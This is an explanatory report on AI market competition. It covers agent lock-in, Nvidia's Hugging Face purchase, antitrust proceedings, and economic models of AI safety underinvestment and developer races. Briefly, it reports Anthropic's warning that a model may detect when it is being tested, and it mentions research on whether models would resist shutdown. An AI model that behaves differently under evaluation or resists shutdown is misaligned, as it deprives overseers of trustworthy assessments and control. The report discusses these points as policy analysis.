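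Switching AI agents is hard for two reasons, which need different remedies. First, the old agent has learned about its user. She could ask it to list her preferences and give the list to a new agent, but she would lose anything the developer stored in a form she cannot read or export. Second, the new agent needs permission to act in her accounts, which depends on companies that may run agents of their own. Google, for example, could let Gemini work more closely with Gmail than it allows an outside agent to, and exporting her preferences would not change that.

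In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's rules, which barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service while Meta's own assistant remained on the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rules that month. Meta replied that it had not built the service for chatbots and that rivals could reach people in many other ways. It later offered rivals access in Europe for a fee.

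Von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive. It is uncertain how strong the lock-in will be, because few people have used one agent long enough to find it hard to leave. But requiring platforms to give outside agents the same access as their own would be easier now than after most people had settled on an agent.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to staff who join Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site when Nvidia announced the deal, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*, and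 they had shared at least 3 million models.

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times that. The price suggests that Nvidia values the site for more than its current sales, though AI companies often sell for very high prices for ordinary reasons such as expected growth.

NDTV reports that the DOJ has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia could do so without banning anything, because many developers would choose its chips for convenience if the site's sample code ran best on them or if support for a new AMD chip arrived months late. Nvidia could also see early which models and companies were becoming popular.

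Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has pledged that the site will stay open to the whole industry's models, clouds and computing platforms, and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this pledge, since more open models mean more demand for chips. But checking that a rival can still use the site is much easier than checking that the rival's chips get equally fast and careful support.

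The deal hardly changes concentration in any single market, because Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly sell different things. The DOJ therefore could not rely on the American presumption against mergers that raise an already high HHI. It would have to show how Nvidia could use Hugging Face against competitors and why doing so would be profitable. The DOJ has not filed a lawsuit, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

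Jurisdiction is the first obstacle to a review in the European Union. Bologa explains that the Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, a threshold Hugging Face does not meet. European regulators are nevertheless scrutinising Nvidia's pledge, and ten civil society groups have asked them to investigate the deal.

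A national authority can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia sued anyway. According to CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai*, Nvidia argues that Italy's power to call in small deals is too loosely defined and that the Commission should have refused the referral. The EU's General Court is due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review Hugging Face through a national referral.

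### Cases and investigations

The table lists the main proceedings over AI or products that distribute it. An investigation does not mean that an authority has found wrongdoing.

| Company, and who is acting | Allegation or question | Latest stage | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (DOJ) | Whether its sales practices and acquisitions harm rivals | Investigation, no lawsuit | Declined to comment, but promises to keep Hugging Face open |
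| Microsoft (FTC) | Whether licensing and bundling lock customers in | Investigation, no lawsuit | Declined to comment, but has blamed some problems on technical differences |
| Microsoft (CMA) | Whether its business software needs special rules | Provisional findings, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 | Promises to cooperate quickly |
| Arm (FTC) | Whether it uses its control of processor designs against rivals in data centre chips | Reported investigation | No public answer in Bologa's account |
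| Google (DOJ and states) | Illegal monopoly in search | Court found a violation in 2024, both sides have appealed | Denies breaking the law |
| Google (European Commission) | Whether it uses publishers' work for AI answers on unfair terms | Investigation opened in December 2025 | Says the case could hold back innovation |
| Meta (European Commission) | Whether it kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp | Investigation opened in December 2025 | Says rivals have other ways to reach users |
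| Apple and OpenAI (Musk's companies) | Whether their iPhone deal shuts out other chatbots | Judge refused to dismiss the suit in late 2025 | Both deny it, and Apple says the deal is not exclusive |

Only the Google search case in this list has led a court to find an illegal monopoly. The CMA's provisional findings are the next strongest. The CMA provisionally found that Microsoft has a strong position in all five kinds of software it examined, including operating systems and office programs, and that customers face barriers to switching. It is deciding whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write rules for the company but would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law. The consultation has closed, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

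The FTC began its Microsoft investigation in November 2024 and has since demanded information from at least six competitors, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. About a third of its early questions to Microsoft concerned AI, including whether the investment in OpenAI led Microsoft to drop AI projects of its own. If it did, the partnership removed a possible competitor. This explanation is hard to prove because companies drop projects for many reasons, and it fits poorly with Microsoft's later development of its own models.

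Musk's companies X and xAI filed an antitrust suit over distribution against Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They allege that building ChatGPT into the iPhone gives OpenAI users and data on a scale rivals cannot match, and that Apple's App Store ranks their chatbot Grok unfairly low. OpenAI called the suit harassment. Judge Mark Pittman let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. The claim about ChatGPT's placement is plausible, since default placement clearly mattered in search. But iPhone owners can download Grok in a minute, so the plaintiffs will need evidence that the default kept many people from trying other chatbots.

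Musk's separate suit in California also accused OpenAI of discouraging investors from funding its competitors. The 2026 trial concerned OpenAI's non-profit mission, and the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had harmed competition.

Some deals, like Microsoft's with Inflection, can escape merger review because no company formally changes hands, which often keeps them below notification thresholds. The UK's CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it, while the European Commission dropped its review for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies structure such deals to avoid notification.

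The CMA also closed its reviews of the Amazon and Google partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, and decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review. All three decisions came before Microsoft's stake in Anthropic, Amazon's in OpenAI and the $250 billion cloud commitment.

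## Why an AI company may spend too little on safety

A developer with no competitors could still spend too little on safety, because it pays for all of the work and gets only part of the benefit. Safety spending here means the money, compute and staff time that go into testing models and researching how to make them safe, plus the revenue a company gives up when it holds a model back. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, argue that the market, liability law and regulation normally push companies to make safe products. They wrote that these pressures seemed weaker for AI companies than in other industries.

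### Where the incentives fall short

An unsafe product can hurt people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Drivers worried about their brakes can buy another make, but pedestrians who might be hit can't put that pressure on the company. Suppose a safeguard for an AI model costs $10 million and would prevent $4 million of harm to customers and $20 million of harm to strangers. A company that cares only about profit will leave it out unless the strangers can make the company pay for the harm to them.

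Courts can make an AI company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns, and its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. Investors valued Anthropic at an estimated $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Suppose it had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that did $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm would be $5 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss would be at most $965 million. If removing the risk cost $2 billion a year, the owners would refuse, although society would gain $3 billion a year.

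The victims might recover much less than $965 billion, because the accident would destroy much of the company's value. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. For the owners of a start-up worth $1 billion, the expected loss from the same accident would be only $1 million a year, so liability gives the largest developers more reason to prevent a disaster than it gives small ones.

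Safety research, like other research, also has spillovers. A company that finds a way to detect deception in a model could keep the method secret to stop rivals from benefiting for free, but that would leave everyone else's models less safe. However, a bad accident at one developer could lead to lost trust and strict regulation for all of them, so each has some reason to help the others avoid one.

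Finally, buyers usually cannot tell how safe a model is. Askell and colleagues compare them to people who cannot judge aviation software. If two chatbots look equally good but one costs $5 more per customer because its developer tested it thoroughly, many buyers will choose the cheaper one, and the careful developer will lose money. Developers also have trouble assessing safety. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told investors that its ability to assess a model's safety faces a "significant limitation" because the model may detect that it is being tested.

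### Why a company may spend enough anyway

Customers who cannot judge a product before buying it can still punish the seller later. A company that expects to sell to the same people for years therefore has a reason to avoid visible failures. This incentive works fairly well for frequent, small failures such as false answers or leaked data, but badly for rare disasters, because a developer with poor safeguards can have a clean record until a disaster happens.

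Business customers may demand more safety than the public does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is believable. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its records. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help strangers build a weapon, so this demand covers only part of safety.

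Insurance could correct some of this underspending on safety. Insurers could charge careless developers higher premiums, giving them a financial reason to be careful before anything went wrong, and could hire experts to judge safety where buyers cannot. But insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are hardly any claims from serious AI accidents. Policies also have limits, so an insurer that covers a developer for up to $1 billion has no financial reason to consider damage above that amount.

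Some safety work pays for itself because it improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on people's ratings of their answers, partly as research on making models follow human intentions, and this also made the models much more useful. Companies need no encouragement to fund work like this. They may spend too little on work that customers never notice, such as studying whether a model would resist being shut down, even if their safety budgets are large.

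Companies also have motives other than profit. As a kind of worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek profit, but they do not find this assumption plausible, since employees and investors care what a company's products do. Anthropic's founders together control a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they can choose to put safety ahead of profit. Thezvi thinks the company's share prospectus played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, investors may know less about this motive than employees do.

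### A model of who pays for safety

These incentives affect several companies at once, because a developer usually sells its model to firms that build products on it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety training such a chain of firms would pay for. In the paper's setup, one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. The model makes their work cheaper, but it also causes accidents, such as bad advice, that cost them money through fines or lost reputation.

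The moves come in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. The provider and each firm separately bargain over the fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and competition sets the prices.

Each firm's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b/(n_eff)^β, where n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra accident cost before anyone does additional training. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents fall as training data grows. The firm's own training data is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the provider's data less effective because it isn't collected for one firm's particular task. The total, n_eff, is the effective amount of safety training.

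Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. Suppose four agencies each handle 1.1 million bookings, and customers see them as close substitutes (γ = 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). Let b = $1 per booking, β = 1 and ρ = ½, so accidents cost $1/n_eff per booking. A batch of training data costs an agency $15,000 and the provider $7,500.

An agency keeps buying batches until the next one saves only as much as it costs. In Tsoy's model this happens at

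n_eff = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a batch and A is the profit an agency loses for each $1 that its cost per booking rises. With m firms selling Q units each,

A = 2Q(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))).

In the example, A is 1.5 million, so n_eff is the square root of 1,500,000/15,000, which is 10. Accidents then cost each agency 10 cents per booking.

### Why competition raises the firms' spending

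When the cost per booking rises by $1 at an agency with 1.1 million bookings, the agency loses $1.5 million, because it also loses customers. Its three rivals gain a total of $1 million, so the four together lose only $0.5 million. Each agency therefore trains partly to win customers from the others, which does not benefit the industry as a whole. If the agencies maximised their joint profit, they would stop at an n_eff of 5.8.

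| What the training level maximises | Loss when one agency's cost per booking rises by $1 ($ million) | Best n_eff | Accident cost to the agency per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency's own profit (the market outcome) | 1.50 | 10.0 | 10.0 cents |
| The industry's joint profit | 0.50 | 5.8 | 17.3 cents |
| Buyers' and sellers' gains together | 1.35 | 9.5 | 10.5 cents |
| The same, counting $2 of harm per booking that the agencies do not pay for | 3.55 | 15.4 | 6.5 cents |

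Competition here makes the agencies train slightly more than is best for buyers and sellers together, but this depends on how similar their services are. With four firms, agencies train more than this level when γ, the measure of similarity, is above ⅔, and less when it is below. If γ were 0.5, each agency would train about 6% too little. Adding competitors does not always increase training, because each firm then sells less and has less to gain from every batch.

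The last row comes from an extension in which Tsoy counts harm to consumers that the firms' fines and lost sales do not cover. The $2 is this harm before any extra training, and it falls with training in the same way as the agencies' own accident costs. When this harm is counted, the agencies' choice of 10 is well below the best level of 15.4. Harm to strangers would be added in the same way.

### Why the provider may do too little

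The provider's training helps all four agencies, but the provider collects only part of the gain. Suppose that it charges a flat subscription and that its bargaining power, φ, is ½, so it gets half of what each agency gains. Tsoy's formula for the provider's training is

n + 1 = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where λ_p is the provider's own price per batch. This gives 2² = 4, so the provider buys three batches. The best number for the industry leaves out φ, because it makes no difference to the group who gets the money. That gives 4² = 16, or 15 batches.

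Going from three batches to 15 would cost the provider $90,000. Each agency could then buy two fewer batches without making its chatbot less safe, saving the four agencies $120,000 in total. The provider could raise its fees by only half of that, $60,000, so it stays at three batches and the industry misses a $30,000 gain. The agencies would be better off paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

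The form of the fee also matters. If the provider charges $1 per booking, it collects $1.1 million from each agency but reduces that agency's profit by $1.5 million. The provider can therefore collect less of what its training is worth, so it buys only about one batch.

In this example, the provider's shortfall wastes money but makes nobody less safe, because the agencies top up their training to 10. With many more customers, the provider's work becomes so valuable that the provider does all the training, so a shortfall can reduce safety. Large developers are probably closer to that situation. Anthropic, for example, had more than 11,900 customers that each generated at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

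The model's main limit is that it leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data, and assumes that no firm drives out the others. The results depend on a link between accidents and costs, which a disaster that bankrupted the firms would break. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful.

The main version of Tsoy's model has one provider, so it cannot show what happens when developers race. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and finds that fees would fall while safety training stayed the same, as long as firms found it hard to switch providers. The sketch covers price competition but leaves out the incentive to release an AI model early.

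### What a minimum standard would change

A regulator could require a minimum amount of safety training from the firms that deploy the model. In the example, a minimum n_eff of 8 would change nothing, because the agencies already choose 10. A minimum of 15 would make each agency buy five more batches for $75,000, and would reduce its accident costs by 3.3 cents per booking. Before subtracting the $75,000, the extra training would add about $17,000 per agency to the industry's joint profit and $45,000 to the combined gains of buyers and sellers. Both benefits are smaller than the cost, so the standard is too strict by either measure. If the harm that the agencies do not pay for is also counted, the benefit rises to $118,000 and the standard is worth its cost.

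A regulator could also set a minimum number of training batches for the provider. Requiring 15 batches would leave safety at 10, because the agencies would cut their own training. It would still produce the $30,000 net gain that bargaining did not, since the agencies would gain $60,000 and the provider would lose $30,000. The rule would make the chatbots safer only if it required more than 99 batches, which would cost far more than letting the agencies do the training.

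Tsoy finds that neither kind of standard reduces total safety training. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, by contrast, a weak standard could backfire. A standard that is too strict could still lead firms to stop using the provider's AI model or drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement. In practice, enforcement would require measuring n_eff, which is hard when even developers struggle to assess their models.

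Fines and subsidies are alternatives. Higher fines lead firms to train more but reduce their earnings, while subsidies lower the price of training but cost public money. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider would have no effect, because the provider would raise its fees to match. New liability would usually increase training, but if most of the cost came from accidents that training cannot prevent, it would mainly reduce profits and so the incentive to invest.

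### What companies, governments and charities spend

No frontier developer seems to publish its total safety spending. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic gave no figure in its draft prospectus and said that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and researchers.

Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This is the best available figure, but it covers only one week. It also depends on best-effort labels, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding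 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that developers report how they divide their compute.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Mint and Business Today describe it as the share of compute in AI-driven research that goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven research. Because of this disagreement, the 6% figure is more reliable to cite.

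If the July week was typical, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026, or 4% of its whole compute bill. That is 6% of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for research and internal use. The figure is probably a little high, because not all internal use is research. It doesn't include salaries.

Safety budgets also leave out the cost of delaying a model as a precaution. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express, and Gan reports that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. Delaying sales of a leading model by a few weeks could cost a company more than a year of safety research does.

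In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had already secured to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said his team had struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received its 20%.

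Even if kept in full, OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its 2023 computing capacity would soon have looked small. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so the promised amount would have been only about 2% of the 2025 total. A pledge of a share of current compute each year would be worth much more, and outsiders could check it more easily.

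Figures for safety staff are also hard to find. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, but that total does not show how many work on safety. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety across the whole field, around 600 of them in technical work. His count probably misses people who do safety work under another job title.

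A third measure is the share of AI articles that concern safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated it at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. That figure is old, and it is weak evidence about companies, which publish only part of their work.

Governments and charities spend modest sums by comparison. Britain gave what is now its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023 for testing models as well as research. The American equivalent received up to $10 million in 2024. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. These sums cover different periods, but together they are less than the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety compute in half a year. A company can therefore spend less on safety than would be best for society and still be one of the largest funders of safety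 research.

None of these figures measures how much a company should spend on safety. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least one-third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, but the one-third figure is the researchers' judgment and covers a broader range of work.

### What more safety compute might achieve

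Gan tries to estimate the benefit of extra safety compute with a model in which most of the important numbers are assumptions. In the model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month period of rapid progress. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely without reducing service to customers too much or delaying progress by more than a year.

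| Quantity | What Gan assumes | What Anthropic's figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research | 5% of all compute | About 6% of research compute in one week |
| Compute for customers | 45% | Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026 |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Spending rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion a quarter in a year |
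| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder case | Nothing |
| Effect of safety research | A 12-month pause would cut the 75% to 40% | Nothing |

The model assumes that 55% of compute initially goes to research, including 5 percentage points for safety. Safety therefore starts with 9% of research compute, compared with 6% in Anthropic's figures.

In the model, safety research has diminishing returns. Half of what the developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute share. Raising safety from 5% to 14.8% of compute therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%. Even so, if the extra compute is taken from customer services, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using more of the extra compute early lowers the chance to 51%, because early findings protect against more of the later danger. If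 the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Customers receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months.

Gan also asks whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capability research. Under the baseline assumptions, it should come from customers if they can use most of the compute freed when the rapid progress ends. Capability research becomes the better source if it takes more than 64% of all compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research may be below 64%.

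These results show how much a large safety budget could matter if the assumptions are right. They do not show that any company spends too little, because the model does not include the developer's aims and its estimate of the danger comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan does note that Anthropic uses most of its compute for things other than serving customers, even though it says they want more than it can supply. Anthropic seems to value research above immediate revenue, and only a small part of that research is on safety.

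### Which benchmark the evidence supports

The argument that AI companies spend too little on safety is weakest when the benchmark is the industry's joint profit. In Tsoy's model, competing firms spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. The provider can spend less, but its customers may make up the difference. Nobody has measured either effect, and a race between developers could change the conclusion.

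It is plausible but unproven that AI companies spend less on safety than would maximize the combined gains of buyers and sellers. In Tsoy's model, firms can spend more or less than that amount, depending on how closely they compete. The model also assumes that accidents cost firms money, which happens only if buyers or regulators notice them. If buyers cannot judge safety, firms will spend less than the model predicts, but there is no good estimate of how much less.

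The argument that a company spends too little on safety is strongest when its spending is compared with what would be best for society as a whole. In the travel example, the agencies train too little once the harm they do not pay for exceeds about 14% of what accidents cost them. Harm that training cannot prevent complicates this, because safer and cheaper products sell more and so cause more of it. But for the accidents that worry critics most, the harm a developer does not pay for could be far above 14% of its own accident costs, since the damage could exceed everything it owns.

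This is a reason to think an AI company may spend too little on safety, but it doesn't establish how much more the company should spend. That would require an estimate of how much risk the next $1 million of safety work would remove. Anthropic, which has more information about this than almost anyone, told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

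## Whether fewer competing developers would be safer

Competition gives a developer another reason to spend too little on safety, because each developer gains by finishing before the others. In most models of such races, having fewer developers is safer. The models differ on how much safer, and on whether it helps for rivals to know each other's progress.

### A race that the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

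A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n teams, each wins one time in n, so the more teams there are, the less this added risk matters to each of them and the less care each takes. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1.

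The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the AI race modeled in "Racing to the Precipice", extra teams never reduce the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when every team knows all of them. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, when enmity between teams (e) is 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (μ) is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

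Knowing rivals' capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any care. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close. It also finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead in performance largely decides the race.

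The gap between rivals also mattered in an experiment with human participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. They were playing a game, so the result is only suggestive about companies, which have lawyers, customers and boards.

In Armstrong's model, merging teams usually lowers the danger, but making defeat less painful can lower it more. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, which takes effect only if all of them sign. If three teams know one another's capabilities and promise half the prize to causes that they value as much as their own profits, the risk falls from 53% to 32%, compared with 42% for two teams without the promise.

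### What it takes to make one developer slow down

Gan (2026), who also wrote the study of safety compute, tries to quantify the race between AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November preprint. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that reach the end of the period earlier have better odds of winning it.

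A month of delay gives safety knowledge time to build up before the models become more dangerous. Gan measures the benefit as the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A lab accepts the delay only if that reduction is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets the number of labs, N, to 3. The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25%, meaning a payoff is worth about that much less for each month it is delayed. The effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, κ, is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize's share of what the whole industry would be worth at the end, π, is 0.5.

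The formula comes from the decision a single lab faces. If it delays by a month, it loses 0.25% in postponed value and κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5%, in reduced chances of the prize, for a total of 2.75%. The lab's own models carry only a third of the industry's danger, and it cannot slow the other two labs, so a month must be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before it will wait. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive later together, so nobody's odds of the prize change. The whole reduction in danger also counts, so the threshold is only r, or 0.25%.

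Suppose the industry has a 25% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Labs racing each other would refuse a month's delay even if it raised that chance to 27%, while labs bound by a common rule would accept a month's delay that raised it only to 25.1%.

The table shows what happens in Gan's main scenario.

| Arrangement | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
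|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95%, the most allowed | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, one of which adopts the common rule's pace alone | Differs by lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs that publish every capability finding at once | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

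In this model, cutting the number of labs from three to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, but two racing labs are still far more dangerous than labs under a common rule. With one lab the formula reduces to r, so a sole lab would choose the same pace as the common rule. Stopping at two developers would give up much of the benefit of competition for only about a third of the possible gain in safety, because most of that gain comes from the final merger.

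### Restraint by one lab, and publishing everything

If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls by about 27% as much as it would if all three had to keep that pace. Milder restraint by one lab has a similarly limited effect. If one lab cuts capability research to 10% of its compute, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

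When one of N labs holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two labs the condition always holds. With three the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four more than eight times. In Gan's scenario the prize is exactly three times as large, so if one of three labs holds back slightly, the others do not respond. Reciprocity is therefore easier with fewer labs, which is an argument for small numbers apart from the race itself.

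Immediate publication slows the labs because a lab that shares every finding at once can't get ahead of the others, so it has nothing to gain from moving faster. Each lab's research also makes the one shared frontier more dangerous, so each lab takes all of that danger into account. Arrow described how a lack of reward discourages invention, and here that effect is useful because it also discourages racing.

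In practice, publication would do much less. A lab that published after six months would keep a six-month head start, and it could do its best work in private. Gan also leaves out that foreign developers would read the findings. If they used them to keep racing, the domestic labs would have slowed down without making the world much safer.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs describe a scenario. The 75% chance of catastrophe, which the study of safety compute also used, and the 18 months both come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose κ so that three labs would do so. The calculation therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward speed for labs to race this fast, not that competition makes them do so.

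If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If that chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three labs race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median estimates from AI researchers were 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not cover a rapid takeoff, for which estimates should be higher, but they suggest that many experts would reject the main scenario.

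The direction of the results deserves more weight than their size. The common rule's 0.06% is close to a complete halt in capability research, and it is optimal in the model partly because the model leaves out revenue from customers and assumes that owners will wait almost six years for their money. No listed company has shareholders that patient. The preprint also has a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and reports having checked the output.

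The effect of adding a lab also depends on whether each lab is assumed to carry less danger as more join. In Gan's main version, three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous than two, because they divide the same total danger. In another version, each lab carries a fixed amount. The hurdle is then about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each one may do less capability research as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

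Having fewer developers might be safer because they would race less, or because there would be fewer places where something could go wrong. A rule or a smaller reward for winning could remove the danger from racing without a merger. Only fewer frontier projects, or better safeguards at each one, would help with the second danger.

### Mergers, budgets and the price of compute

In both versions of Gan's model, a new lab brings its own compute, whereas a merger or break-up would redistribute the industry's existing compute and leave the total roughly unchanged. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this second case, with firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. This is therefore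 better evidence than Gan's about breaking up the leading developers.

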